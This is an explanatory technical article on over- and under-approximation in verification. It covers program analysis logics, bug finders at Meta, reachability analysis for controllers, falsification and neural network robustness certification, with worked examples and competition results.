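# Over-approximation and under-approximation in AI safety methods

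## Two ways to be wrong about what a system can do

Over-approximation and under-approximation are two ways of replacing a set that nobody can work out exactly with one that people can work out. An over-approximation contains everything in the original set and possibly more, while an under-approximation contains only members of the original set and possibly leaves some out. Both terms come from program analysis, the study of what programs can do. The same problem arises wherever people check AI systems, including in mathematical proofs about neural networks, explanations of how a network computes its answers, safety tests, measurements of dangerous capabilities, and monitors that watch a deployed model. In every case the checker examines a substitute for everything the system could do. A substitute that is too large leads to warnings about things the system cannot do, and one that is too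 small leads people to overlook things it can do.

### Behaviours, bounds and why exact answers are rare

B is the set of all behaviours a system can produce under the conditions of interest. A behaviour might be an input and its label for an image classifier, a path through a room for a robot, or a whole conversation for a chatbot. U is the unsafe set, which contains the behaviours that somebody has decided must not occur. The system is safe, relative to that decision, when B and U share no members.

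An outer bound is a set O that contains all of B, and an inner bound is a set I that lies inside B, so I ⊆ B ⊆ O. If O does not overlap U, neither does B, and the system is safe. If I and U share a member, that member is a real behaviour and the system is unsafe. A concrete input or run that shows a behaviour is possible is called a witness.

Neither inference holds in reverse. If O overlaps U, the overlap may contain only things the system never does, and reporting it as a danger is then a false alarm. If I and U do not overlap, the system may still have unsafe behaviours outside I. Failing to report a real danger is called a miss.

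We need bounds because B itself is hard to compute. One obstacle is Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*). A semantic property concerns what a program does when it runs, such as whether it ever stops, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For any such property, no single procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether the program has it. Meyer, in *Soundness and completeness*, warns against reading too much into such results. They rule out a perfect analyser for all programs, but there are analysers that answer correctly about a great many particular programs.

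The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Cousot (2015) notes that considering only systems with finitely many states avoids every problem except combinatorial explosion. Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues (2018) illustrate the scale in *RacerD* with two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) of forty instructions each, which can interleave in about 10²³ ways. An analyser that checked a billion interleavings every second would need more than 3.4 million years to get through them.

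For a neural network of fixed size that takes inputs of fixed size and precision, the obstacle to an exact answer is the number of possible inputs. Even a very small greyscale image, 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different values. Rice's theorem is not an obstacle here, because the network is a finite object. Both obstacles apply to an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs.

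### One function, two bounds

Suppose a system takes a number x between 0 and 1 and returns f(x) = x − x². We can use basic calculus to find that the output peaks at x = 0.5 and that its exact range is [0, 0.25]. Now suppose we couldn't compute the exact range, as we can't for most real systems.

Interval arithmetic produces an outer bound. It replaces each number with an interval and carries out each operation so that the result contains every possible answer. Here x lies in [0, 1], and so does x². The smallest conceivable difference is 0 − 1 = −1 and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1, which gives [−1, 1]. That interval does contain the true range, and it is eight times as wide. The calculation has lost track of the fact that both terms contain the same x: an output of 1 would require x to be 1 in the first term and 0 in the second. Writing the same function as x(1 − x) gives [0, 1] instead, so the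 surplus is a product of the method and no property of f. (Cutting [0, 1] into pieces shrinks it further.)

Sampling gives an inner bound. Trying x = 0, 0.2 and 1 gives 0, 0.16 and 0, so the outputs known to be possible are 0 and 0.16.

| Claim | Truth | Interval [−1, 1] | Samples 0 and 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f never exceeds 1 | true | proves it | leave it open |
| f never exceeds 0.3 | true | leaves it open | leave it open |
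| f never exceeds 0.2 | false | leaves it open | leave it open |
| f never exceeds 0.1 | false | leaves it open | refute it, since f(0.2) = 0.16 |

The middle rows show both errors. The interval extends to 1, so it cannot prove that f never exceeds 0.3, even though that claim is true. An analyst who treated the failed proof as a sign of danger would be raising a false alarm. The claim that f never exceeds 0.2 is false, because f(0.5) = 0.25. f exceeds 0.2 between roughly 0.28 and 0.72, nearly 45 percent of the inputs, but all three samples fell outside that range. An analyst who took the low readings as proof would have accepted the false claim.

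A tester needs a witness to show that a behavior is possible and an outer bound to rule it out. Taking more samples does not remove the need for the bound. Even after a thousand readings below 0.3, f could be higher between them. The tester could rule that out only by knowing something that limits f there, such as how steeply it can rise, and that knowledge is itself an outer bound.

The interval calculation is a simple case of abstract interpretation, a general theory of program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The analyst picks a family of descriptions, such as intervals, and runs the program on descriptions instead of values. Each instruction maps one description to another that covers every result the instruction could produce. Because a loop might repeat any number of times, the analysis switches to a wider description there so that its result stops changing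 after finitely many rounds. Cousot (2021) writes in *Abstract interpretation* that the resulting proof is correct and the analysis always terminates, but it may be inconclusive.

A short program shows how over-approximation can cause a false alarm. The program takes an odd whole number between −3 and 3, drops any minus sign, and divides by the result, so the divisor is always 1 or 3. The analysis represents values as intervals, which cannot express that a number is odd. It therefore starts from [−3, 3], computes [0, 3] for the divisor, and cannot rule out a division by zero, even though none can occur.

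### Safe, unsafe, unknown

A method that reports only what has been established needs three verdicts. It returns "safe" when an outer bound does not overlap the unsafe set, "unsafe" when it has a witness, and "unknown" otherwise. A tool that can only prove safety, or only find witnesses, is never wrong if it returns "unknown" in all other cases. Errors arise when someone treats every "unknown" as "unsafe", which produces false alarms, or as "safe", which produces misses.

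The International Competition on Software Verification assigns points to each kind of answer. In the category that Sultan and colleagues studied, the question is whether a C program always stops. A correct "it stops" earns 2 points. A correct "it can run forever" earns 1, but only if a separate checker accepts the accompanying description of the endless run. "Unknown" earns nothing. Wrongly reporting an endless run loses 16 points, and wrongly reporting that a program stops loses 32. The penalty for missing an endless run is therefore twice the penalty for a false alarm. This ratio reflects a judgement about software that hangs, and a different use would call for a different ratio.

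Sultan and colleagues ran language models from 2024 and 2025 on the competition's 2,328 programs. The best model, GPT-5, classified nearly all of the programs correctly. But when it correctly reported that a program could run forever, the checker accepted its witness, a description of the endless run, only 41 percent of the time. Most of the rejected witnesses were well formed but wrong. A correct verdict without a valid witness may still hint at where to look, but the competition awards it no points because a sceptic has no way to check it.

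### Two logics for the two directions

Logicians have a calculus for each direction. Tony Hoare published the older one in 1969. A Hoare triple, {p} c {q}, relates a condition p on the state before a program c runs to a condition q on the state afterwards. A state here means a value for every variable. Peter O'Hearn published a counterpart, incorrectness logic, in 2020, with triples in the form [p] c [q]. Möller, O'Hearn and Hoare, in *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness*, define both by way of sp(c, p), the exact set of states that c can reach from p:

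- {p} c {q} holds when q ⊇ sp(c, p), so q is an outer bound on the reachable states.
- [p] c [q] holds when q ⊆ sp(c, p), so q is an inner bound.

Their running example is a loop that starts with x = 0 and adds 1 any number of times. The reachable states are exactly those with x ≥ 0. The postcondition x ≥ 1 gives a valid incorrectness triple because the loop can reach every positive whole number, but it doesn't give a valid Hoare triple because the loop may also stop at 0.

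*On Extending Incorrectness Logic with Backwards Reasoning* (Verbeek, Sefat and colleagues, 2025) gives one example where only the Hoare triple is valid and another where only the incorrectness triple is. In the first, x starts at 9, the program runs y := x + 1, and the condition afterwards is y = 10. The Hoare triple is valid because y always ends up as 10. The incorrectness triple is invalid because the condition also covers the state where y is 10 and x is 0, which the program cannot reach from x = 9. In the second example, the program sets y to a random number, and the condition afterwards is y < 10. The incorrectness triple is valid because every value below 10 can come up, but the Hoare triple is invalid because larger values can come up too.

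The lecture notes *Program analysis* (Bruni and Gori, 2024) set out a rule, which O'Hearn called the principle of denial, that connects the two logics. If an incorrectness triple starts from a condition that a Hoare triple covers and reaches a state that the Hoare triple excludes, then the Hoare triple is false. This is the formal version of producing a witness. For the function above, [x = 0.5] y := x − x² [x = 0.5 and y = 0.25] refutes {0 ≤ x ≤ 1} y := x − x² {y ≤ 0.2}.

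*Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale* (O'Hearn, 2023), a keynote, describes what an analyst can leave out in each direction. Someone proving a program correct must consider every path through it but can discard information along each path. To prove it incorrect, they can skip whole paths, as long as they keep the information along the ones they follow. Interval arithmetic lost the fact that the two x's were equal, while the three samples left out x = 0.5.

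A bug finder that drops paths can run much faster and still find nearly all the issues it would otherwise find. O'Hearn reported that one bug finder, when limited to 20 alternatives at a time, found 97 percent of the issues that it found with a limit of 50, and ran 2.75 times as fast. Nobody knows how many bugs both searches missed.

### What the bug finders at Meta found

RacerD, the tool that Blackshear and colleagues built at Facebook (now Meta), began as an attempt to prove that a program contained no data races. A data race occurs when two threads touch the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes to it. In early 2016 the team was devising the algorithms and expected a proof of concept to take about two years. Later that year, engineers on the company's Android app asked for help finding races soon, because they were about to convert part of the News Feed from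 one thread to many. The requirements they sketched with the researchers began with "high signal", meaning races that developers would find useful and act on, and included reports within 15 minutes on a codebase of millions of lines.

The RacerD team gave up on proving that code has no data races. Blackshear and colleagues report that in a little over a year of use, developers used RacerD's reports to fix more than 2,500 issues before the code reached production. In the same period, the team heard of only three races that RacerD had missed, and traced all three to mistakes in the tool's own code. That number is reassuring, but it is also an under-approximation, because it includes only the misses that somebody noticed.

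*A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey, 2018) describes two attempts to make RacerD miss fewer races. One tracked references that escape the part of the program that declares them, and the other tracked different names for the same piece of memory. Both raised too many false alarms to go into production. RacerD itself over-approximates by treating every branch of a program as one that could run, then under-approximates by looking only for certain races among the results. The researchers proved that a modified version never raises a false alarm, on assumptions that include programs without recursion (functions that call themselves). The modified version produced between 10 and 57 percent fewer reports on their test projects.

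Later tools built on incorrectness logic. Le, Raad and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, ran one called Pulse-X on the encryption library OpenSSL and found 15 new bugs, which the maintainers confirmed and fixed. A maintainer first dismissed one report as a false alarm because the function in question halts the program whenever a memory request fails. The error trace from Pulse-X, which served as a witness to the bug, led to a second function with the same name, in a different file, that did not halt. The maintainer then accepted the bug. At Meta, a related tool called Pulse used a slightly relaxed version of the same reporting rule, and developers fixed over 80 percent of the bugs it reported.

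The guarantee of no false alarms holds only where the tool's model of the world is accurate. *Non-Termination Proving* (Vanegue, Villard and colleagues, 2025) applied Pulse∞, a tool for finding endless loops and endless recursion, to more than 100 million lines of code. Pulse∞ found over 30 previously unknown bugs and raised 203 false alarms. The theory behind the tool permits no false alarms, but it assumes an accurate model of how outside library code behaves, which the tool often lacked. The number of false alarms is small for that much code, but there were still several for every real bug found. In code review at Meta, where the tool checked only for endless recursion in a single codebase, there were virtually no false alarms.

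Developers are usually said to have preferred these tools because people stop reading warnings when too many are irrelevant. Meyer states this as a golden rule of the trade, that "false alarms kill an analyzer". Meta's experience supports this, though timing also mattered. According to O'Hearn, developers there fixed almost none of the issues from Infer, an earlier analyser, when it sent them lists after the code had gone in, and about 70 percent when the same analysis commented on changes during review. The analysis had not improved, so some of the apparent preference about errors was a preference about timing. A missed bug in a phone app can usually be repaired later, but where a single miss could be catastrophic, many false alarms might be preferable.

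### "Sound" and "complete"

The standard terms for these guarantees are known to cause confusion. A verifier is sound if every system it declares safe is safe, and complete if it declares every safe system safe. A sound verifier therefore never misses an unsafe system, and a complete one never raises a false alarm. Teaching slides from the University of Washington use the terms this way and link soundness to over-approximation and completeness to under-approximation. Meyer points out that either property is easy to get alone, since an analysis that rejects every program is sound and one that accepts every program is complete.

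Builders of bug finders often use "sound" and "complete" the other way round. Vanegue and colleagues write that under-approximation ensures the soundness of Pulse∞. Gorogiannis and colleagues note that the property "every report is a true positive" is called "complete" among static analysts and sometimes "sound" among people who work on testing. The usage varies because, in logic, a system is sound if everything it proves is true. A verifier is meant to prove that bugs are absent, so a sound one misses no bugs, whereas a bug finder is meant to prove that bugs are present, so a sound one raises no false alarms. The meaning of "sound" in a description of a tool therefore depends on what the tool is meant to prove.

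### Which set, and which errors have a direction

"Over-approximation" is similarly ambiguous unless we know which set the method bounds. Meyer's essay illustrates this with dead code, the parts of a program that can never run. Suppose an analysis wrongly classifies some live code as dead. A style checker that warns programmers about dead code would raise a false alarm, but a compiler that deletes dead code would remove something the program needs, which is the dangerous kind of error.

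More generally, over-approximating the dangerous cases means under-approximating the permitted ones. Suppose a guard for f should block every input whose output exceeds 0.2, and a cautious version blocks every input between 0.2 and 0.8. This guard lets nothing dangerous through, but it also blocks x = 0.25, where the output is only 0.1875. The inputs it blocks are an outer bound on the dangerous ones, and the inputs it allows are an inner bound on the permitted ones, so the same guard could correctly be called an over-approximation or an under-approximation. A list of known attacks on a chatbot is instead an inner bound on the dangerous requests, so a guard that blocks only the listed attacks lets new ones through.

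Random noise, by contrast, has no fixed direction. Suppose the instrument that reads f is off by up to 0.06 either way. At the peak, a true value of 0.25 might read as 0.31 and set off a false alarm against a limit of 0.3, or it might read as 0.19 and wrongly pass a limit of 0.2. Averaging many readings would fix both problems if the errors balance out. But repeating the interval calculation gives [−1, 1] every time, and repeating the readings at 0, 0.2 and 1 never reveals the peak.

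Even when the test inputs are chosen at random, the error can go in only one direction if the readings are exact. Three inputs drawn uniformly from [0, 1] would all fail to expose the false limit of 0.2 about 17 percent of the time, but no draw could produce a false alarm.

A language model's answers vary from run to run, and Sultan and colleagues dealt with this separately from the question of proof. They drew ten answers per program and returned "unknown" unless the answers agreed, which raised the competition score of one model, Qwen3-32B, from 225 to 2,895. This filters out errors that differ between runs, but if the model makes the same error in all ten answers, the method still returns the wrong answer.

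## Reachability analysis: enclosing every state a system can enter

Reachability analysis bounds the states that a system such as a car, an aircraft or a robot can enter. A state is a list of numbers, such as position and speed, that describes the system at one moment. Engineers write the motion as a differential equation, ẋ = f(x, w), where x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change, and w is an outside disturbance, such as wind, that can take any value in a known range. The reachable set at time t contains every state the system could be in at t if it starts anywhere in a set X₀ and the disturbance stays within its range. The reachable tube is the union of the reachable sets for all times from 0 to T.

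For many types of system, no algorithm can always decide in a finite number of steps whether the system can reach a given state. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) notes that this is true even of some systems that only move at constant rates and switch between them. Tools therefore compute bounds, usually outer ones. Most extend numerical simulation by starting from the whole set X₀ instead of a single point and moving it forward one short time step at a time.

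### Boxes and the wrapping effect

The simplest sets to push forward are boxes, with one interval for each state variable. Ramon Moore developed a method of this kind in the 1960s, and *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) describes its two stages. The method first finds a rough box that contains every trajectory throughout the time step. It then uses that box to bound the error of a more accurate formula, which gives a tighter box for the end of the step. This becomes the starting set for the next step.

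The true set is rarely a box, so each box includes some states that the system cannot reach. The next step starts from those states too and has to enclose wherever they lead, a problem called the wrapping effect.

Moore's example is a system in which every point circles the origin at the same steady rate, so a square of starting states keeps its size and shape as it turns. Suppose the square's sides are 1 unit long and parallel to the axes, and each time step turns it by 45 degrees. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides of √2 and twice the square's area. The next step turns this box instead of the square, so the upright box around it has sides of 2. After eight steps the square is back where it began, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide as the square.

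Shorter steps make the error worse. A turn through a small angle θ multiplies the width by cos θ + sin θ, so a full circle in sixteen steps makes the box about 72 times too wide. As the steps shrink further, the factor approaches e^(2π), about 535. The error arises because a box cannot represent the fact that the tilted square reaches its largest horizontal position at only one height.

### Zonotopes and Taylor models

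A zonotope is a set that can tilt. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ, called generators, and contains every point

c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ, with each αᵢ between −1 and 1.

The square above is a zonotope with generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). A tool can rotate it exactly by rotating the centre and the two generators, so after eight steps the computed set is the original square. However, disturbances add new generators at every step. Tools eventually replace several generators with fewer, larger ones, which brings back some over-approximation.

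Zonotopes have no dents or bends, but nonlinear motion can bend a straight-sided set into a banana shape. A Taylor model can follow the bend with a polynomial, plus an interval, called the remainder, that covers whatever the polynomial leaves out. For x between −0.693 and 0.693, Neher and colleagues enclose eˣ in 1 + x + x²/2 + [−0.112, 0.112]. A computer can handle the polynomial part with ordinary algebra, which, unlike interval arithmetic, preserves the link between different occurrences of x.

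A remainder is valid only on the range for which it was computed. Neher and colleagues give an example in which the formula for eˣ is applied to cos x, which can be as large as 1 and so falls outside that range. The resulting interval for e^(cos 0) is [2.339, 2.662], which excludes the true value of about 2.718. Recomputing the remainder for inputs between −1 and 1 gives a valid outer bound, but the interval is much wider.

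### Which bound a claim needs

Simulations find individual reachable states, which already form an inner bound, but some uses need a whole region. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) belongs to a line of work that tracks only the boundary of the starting set. If there is no disturbance and only one trajectory passes through each state, the boundary of the starting set moves to the boundary of the reachable set. An outer bound on the boundary of the reachable set is a thin band. Any connected region that avoids this band and contains one state known to be reachable lies entirely inside the reachable set, so it is an inner bound.

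The right direction depends on the claim:

| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| The system never enters the obstacle | An outer bound on the reachable tube that misses the obstacle |
| The system always ends in the target | An outer bound on the final states that lies inside the target |
| The system can enter the obstacle | One reachable state inside the obstacle |
| A controller can steer the system to the target from here | An inner bound on the states from which success is assured, containing the present state |

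The last row concerns backward reachability, which works back from a target or a danger to the earlier states that lead to it. For example, a car travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second needs 20²/(2a) metres to stop if its brakes slow it by a metres per second squared. If a is between 4 and 6, depending on the road, the stopping distance is between 33 and 50 metres.

An engineer who wants to guarantee that the car can stop must use 50 metres. Distances of 50 metres or more form an inner bound on the states from which stopping is assured, so distances below 50 metres form an outer bound on the states from which a crash is unavoidable. A device that should tighten the seat belts only when a crash is certain must use 33 metres, because it needs an inner bound on the states from which a crash is unavoidable.

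### The Hamilton–Jacobi formulation

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability extends this braking calculation to systems with no simple formula. It gives each state x a number V, the smallest distance to the danger that will occur under the best control and the worst disturbance. For the car, V is the present distance minus the stopping distance. A negative V means that no control can guarantee avoiding the danger. Writing u for the control, V satisfies

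∂V/∂t + min{0, max_u min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w)} = 0.

A solver works backwards from a final time, when V is the distance to the danger, negative inside it. The expression with max and min is the fastest rate at which the controller can increase V despite the worst disturbance. The outer "min" with 0 is needed because moving away later does not undo a crash. For a target instead of a danger, V measures distance to the target, and max and min are swapped. The states with V at or below 0 are then those from which the controller can force the system to reach the target.

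In practice, computers solve the equation approximately on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points and a quadrotor drone's twelve need 10²⁴. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) cites this exponential growth as a reason to prefer set propagation, since the computation that many such methods need grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

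A grid solution also needs a known error limit before it can serve as an outer or inner bound, because the error could go in either direction. If the computed V is wrong by at most ε, the states with computed V below ε include every doomed state, and those with computed V below −ε include only doomed states.

### Falsification: looking for one bad trajectory

Falsification tools simulate trajectories one after another, looking for one that breaks the requirement, instead of enclosing every trajectory. Most tools guide the search with robustness, the margin by which a trajectory satisfies the requirement. A negative value means the trajectory violates it.

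*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. Robustness is 120 minus the peak speed in that period. The search chooses seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. With the brake off and full throttle at only the first three settings, the car's speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so it passes. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and fails.

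That violation is obvious to anyone who has driven a car, yet random search can easily miss it. The task is part of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test or verify continuous systems and hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. Each tool gets ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* that random sampling found no violation in ten runs, a total of 15,000 simulations. Three tools that use optimisation also found none. FalCAuN found a violation in every run, probably because it tries only a few settings, including the extremes of full throttle and no brake.

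In all ten of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' runs, GPT-5 mini, a language model, found the violation on its first simulation. The names of the inputs seem to have mattered a lot. When the prompt identified the inputs only by number, a smaller model needed 25 simulations on average and failed in one run out of ten. When the prompt included the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed" and the text of the requirement, the smaller model needed 1.4 simulations on average and never failed. But on four of the competition's 21 requirements, GPT-5 mini found no violation in any run, although another tool had found one every time. The researchers allowed GPT-5 mini only 100 simulations per run, and this limit may explain part of the difference. Either way, a result of "no violation found" depends on the search as much as on the system.

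A reported violation also needs checking. Khandait and colleagues replayed the submitted inputs and could not confirm some of FalCAuN's results, because that tool ignores part of what happens between its sampling points. Rounding errors in a simulator can also produce false violations. When CORA, a reachability tool, finds a simulation that violates the specification, it computes a reachable set around that single run. If this narrow outer bound lies wholly in the unsafe region, the violation is real.

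### When a neural network steers

If a neural network controls the system, the tool must bound both the network's output and the resulting motion at every control step. Any over-approximation error in one step adds extra states that the tool must account for in the next.

The computed range can grow quickly when a tool ignores how a controller's output depends on the state. Suppose a controller reads a position x and moves the system by −x/2, halving its distance from zero at every step. Starting from [−1, 1], the true range after ten steps is about [−0.001, 0.001]. If a tool keeps only the range of the controller's outputs, [−0.5, 0.5], and discards which output goes with which position, it must allow for a system at 1 moving another 0.5 outwards. Its range therefore grows to [−1.5, 1.5] after one step and about [−58, 58] after ten. Better tools avoid this by keeping a formula that relates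 the output to the state.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 such problems, most of them from vehicles, aircraft and robots. Some problems have several versions, and only CORA has results for all of them.

| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
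| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach never gave opposite verdicts on the same task. The exception is immrax, which falsified a pendulum controller that the other three verified. It had analysed a different system, in which the network adjusts its output continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so both verdicts can be right. (The report is inconsistent about another immrax result, on the attitude control of a rotating body: the table lists it as falsified and the text as verified.)

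An "unknown" in the table often reflects the tool's precision rather than the controller's quality. JuliaReach verified the quadrotor only from a starting set one hundredth as wide in each of the six directions that vary. CORA verified the full starting set in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach also verified it, but had to cut the set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. Cutting helps because each piece produces less surplus, but the number of pieces multiplies with every variable that needs cutting.

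Frequent control steps are especially difficult for the tools because each step can add error. In one task, a controller balances a pole on a cart for 10 seconds and adjusts its output every 0.02 seconds, so error can enter 500 times. The table lists this task as verified for CORA, although CORA succeeded only after shrinking the starting set to 40 percent of its width in each of four directions, which left under 3 percent of the original volume.

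How a controller is trained also affects how easily a tool can verify it. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the standard way for a robot that must avoid an obstacle, and about 2 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states. The competition's networks are all small, with at most a thousand neurons, and the verdicts have hardly changed since 2025.

### Aircraft collision avoidance, for ten seconds and for ever

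One competition task concerns VerticalCAS, a set of neural networks that advise a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below an intruder for ten seconds. The task covers four initial rates of descent and a range of relative altitudes only 4 feet wide.

A pilot can follow most advisories with any of several accelerations. Because some tools cannot cover every combination, the rules let them assume that the pilot always picks either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. CORA and CROWN-Reach both verified a descent at 22.5 feet per second under the "middle" assumption and falsified it under the other. The "middle" proof over-approximates the motion but under-approximates the pilot's choices, so it cannot rule out a collision if the pilot picks a different acceleration.

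None of the verified tasks in the competition lasts longer than 20 seconds. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer objected in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) that such time limits are often too short for real use, since a cruise control must be safe however long the trip is. A proof without a time limit needs an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. Reachability tools can sometimes find one by showing that a later reachable set fits inside an earlier one. The rotating square returns exactly to its starting position after one full turn, so an exact computation of that turn would cover all later times, but a box that is 16 times too wide does not fit inside the starting square.

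Teuber and colleagues get their invariant from existing work in control theory. Their method, VerSAILLE, begins with a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. It requires an existing proof that any controller that obeys the envelope is safe and keeps the system inside the invariant. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, which can express claims similar to Hoare triples about programs that include differential equations. VerSAILLE then turns the envelope into a condition that the network must choose a permitted action in every state of the invariant. If it does, every step that starts inside the invariant also ends there, so a system that starts there never leaves. Over-approximation error doesn't accumulate because the method doesn't propagate sets of states through time.

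The condition usually contains squares and other nonlinear terms, such as stopping distances, which most network verifiers cannot handle. The researchers' second method, Mosaic, encloses the curves between straight lines and passes the simpler problem to an existing verifier. Because this over-approximation can produce false counterexamples, Mosaic checks the original condition exactly in each region where the verifier reports a counterexample. The exact check is manageable because these networks are piecewise linear and act as a single linear function within each region.

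Teuber and colleagues checked eight collision-avoidance networks, one for each previous advisory other than "clear of conflict", at relative altitudes of up to 8,000 feet in either direction. Two networks passed, those used after "do not climb" and "do not descend". The "do not climb" network passed only because the exact check removed false counterexamples. The other six failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples each. In one encounter, a network's advice changed from climb to descend, and a near collision followed six seconds later.

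A network that breaks an envelope won't necessarily cause a crash, because an envelope may forbid some safe actions. A pass is the stronger result, but the two proofs assume that the intruder flies level and ignore any "clear of conflict" advice the networks give. When the researchers searched encounters with climbing or descending intruders, they found counterexamples for those two networks as well.

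## Neural network verification: certificates and attacks

Neural network verification means checking whether a network gives an acceptable output for every input in a given region. A reachability tool has to do this at every control step, but most research on verification concerns image classifiers. Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

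### When a classifier is robust

A classifier takes an input x, such as the colour values of an image, and computes a score fᵢ(x) for each class i. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Suppose the right answer for x is class y. The verifier considers a box containing every input x′ whose values each differ from those of x by at most ε. The margin at x′ is the lead of the right class over its closest rival:

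m(x′) = f_y(x′) − max_{i≠y} fᵢ(x′).

The network is robust at x if m(x′) > 0 for every x′ in the box, that is, if the smallest margin in the box is positive. An attack computes the margin at particular points, and the lowest value it finds is an upper bound on the smallest margin. A verifier that encloses the network's outputs over the box gives a lower bound. A lower bound above zero certifies that the network is robust at x, while any point where an attack finds a margin of zero or below is a witness that it is not.

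Many of the results below use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The usual values of ε are 2/255 and 8/255, which allow each colour value to change by up to 2 or 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

### Intervals and straight lines

Most of the networks in this research alternate weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from the input box and uses interval arithmetic to bound the outputs of each layer in turn. For example, the small network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, so its true range for x in [−1, 1] is [0, 1]. Each neuron receives an input in [−1, 1] and produces an output in [0, 1], so IBP gives [0, 2] for their sum. This range is too wide because, as with x − x², interval arithmetic ignores that both terms depend on the same x.

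A linear relaxation keeps track of x. If a neuron's input z can be anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the graph of ReLU lies on or below the straight line that joins its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The ReLU graph also lies on or above the lines 0 and z, which form a triangle with the upper bound line. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the first neuron outputs at most (x + 1)/2 and the second at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1 because x cancels. Neither neuron's output can be negative, so the relaxation gives a range of [0, 1] for their sum, which is the true range.

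CROWN, an algorithm from 2018, applies this idea to deep networks, using one line above and one line below each neuron. It works backward from the output layer by layer, replacing each neuron with one of its lines, until only a linear function of the input is left. The extremes of a linear function over a box are easy to compute. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points out that methods that give both lines the same slope are propagating zonotopes. CROWN allows the slopes to differ, which gives better results.

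### Exact answers

A ReLU neuron has two modes, on, when its input is positive and passes through unchanged, and off, when it outputs 0. Once we fix the mode of every neuron, the network is a linear function, and a linear program can find the smallest margin among the inputs that produce those modes. An exact verifier has to cover every combination of modes. Bounds often show that a neuron stays in one mode throughout the box, but k undecided neurons can leave up to 2ᵏ combinations.

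One family of exact verifiers uses SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which fix modes one neuron at a time and abandon a combination as soon as its constraints contradict each other. The solver checks whether any input in the region produces an unsafe output, as Shmuel and Katz (2026) describe in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*. If the result is "satisfiable", the solver's solution is a witness, an input that produces an unsafe output, while "unsatisfiable" means that the network is safe on that region.

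Another family uses mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which represents a neuron's mode by a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. The neuron's output h then satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces h = z, and δ = 0 forces h = 0. If δ can take any value from 0 to 1, the constraints describe exactly the triangle of the linear relaxation. The relaxation is therefore the exact problem without the requirement that each neuron be fully on or off.

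Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the exact problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but every known method for finding one, or showing that none exists, can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. That is the worst case, and verification has become much faster in practice. One set of 186 tasks, on networks of 300 neurons that advise aircraft when to turn, originally took from seconds to days per task, and some tasks never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have now solved all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per task.

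### The convex relaxation barrier

Linear relaxations are much faster than exact methods, but the triangle relaxation limits how tight they can be. For example, a network can find the larger of two numbers a and b, each between 0 and 1, by computing b + ReLU(a − b). Its output never exceeds 1. The neuron's input a − b lies in [−1, 1], so the triangle only guarantees that the neuron outputs at most (a − b + 1)/2. The bound on the whole network is then (a + b + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both numbers are 1. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a proof that the triangle is inexact for every ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers.

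To measure how much this matters in practice, Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that the triangle allows for a range of image classifiers. These bounds were only slightly better than those from a much faster method. The smallest change that an attack found to fool a network was still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest change that the best bounds could certify as harmless. They called this limit a convex relaxation barrier. Solving the same relaxed problem more accurately would not help much, so progress required a different relaxation.

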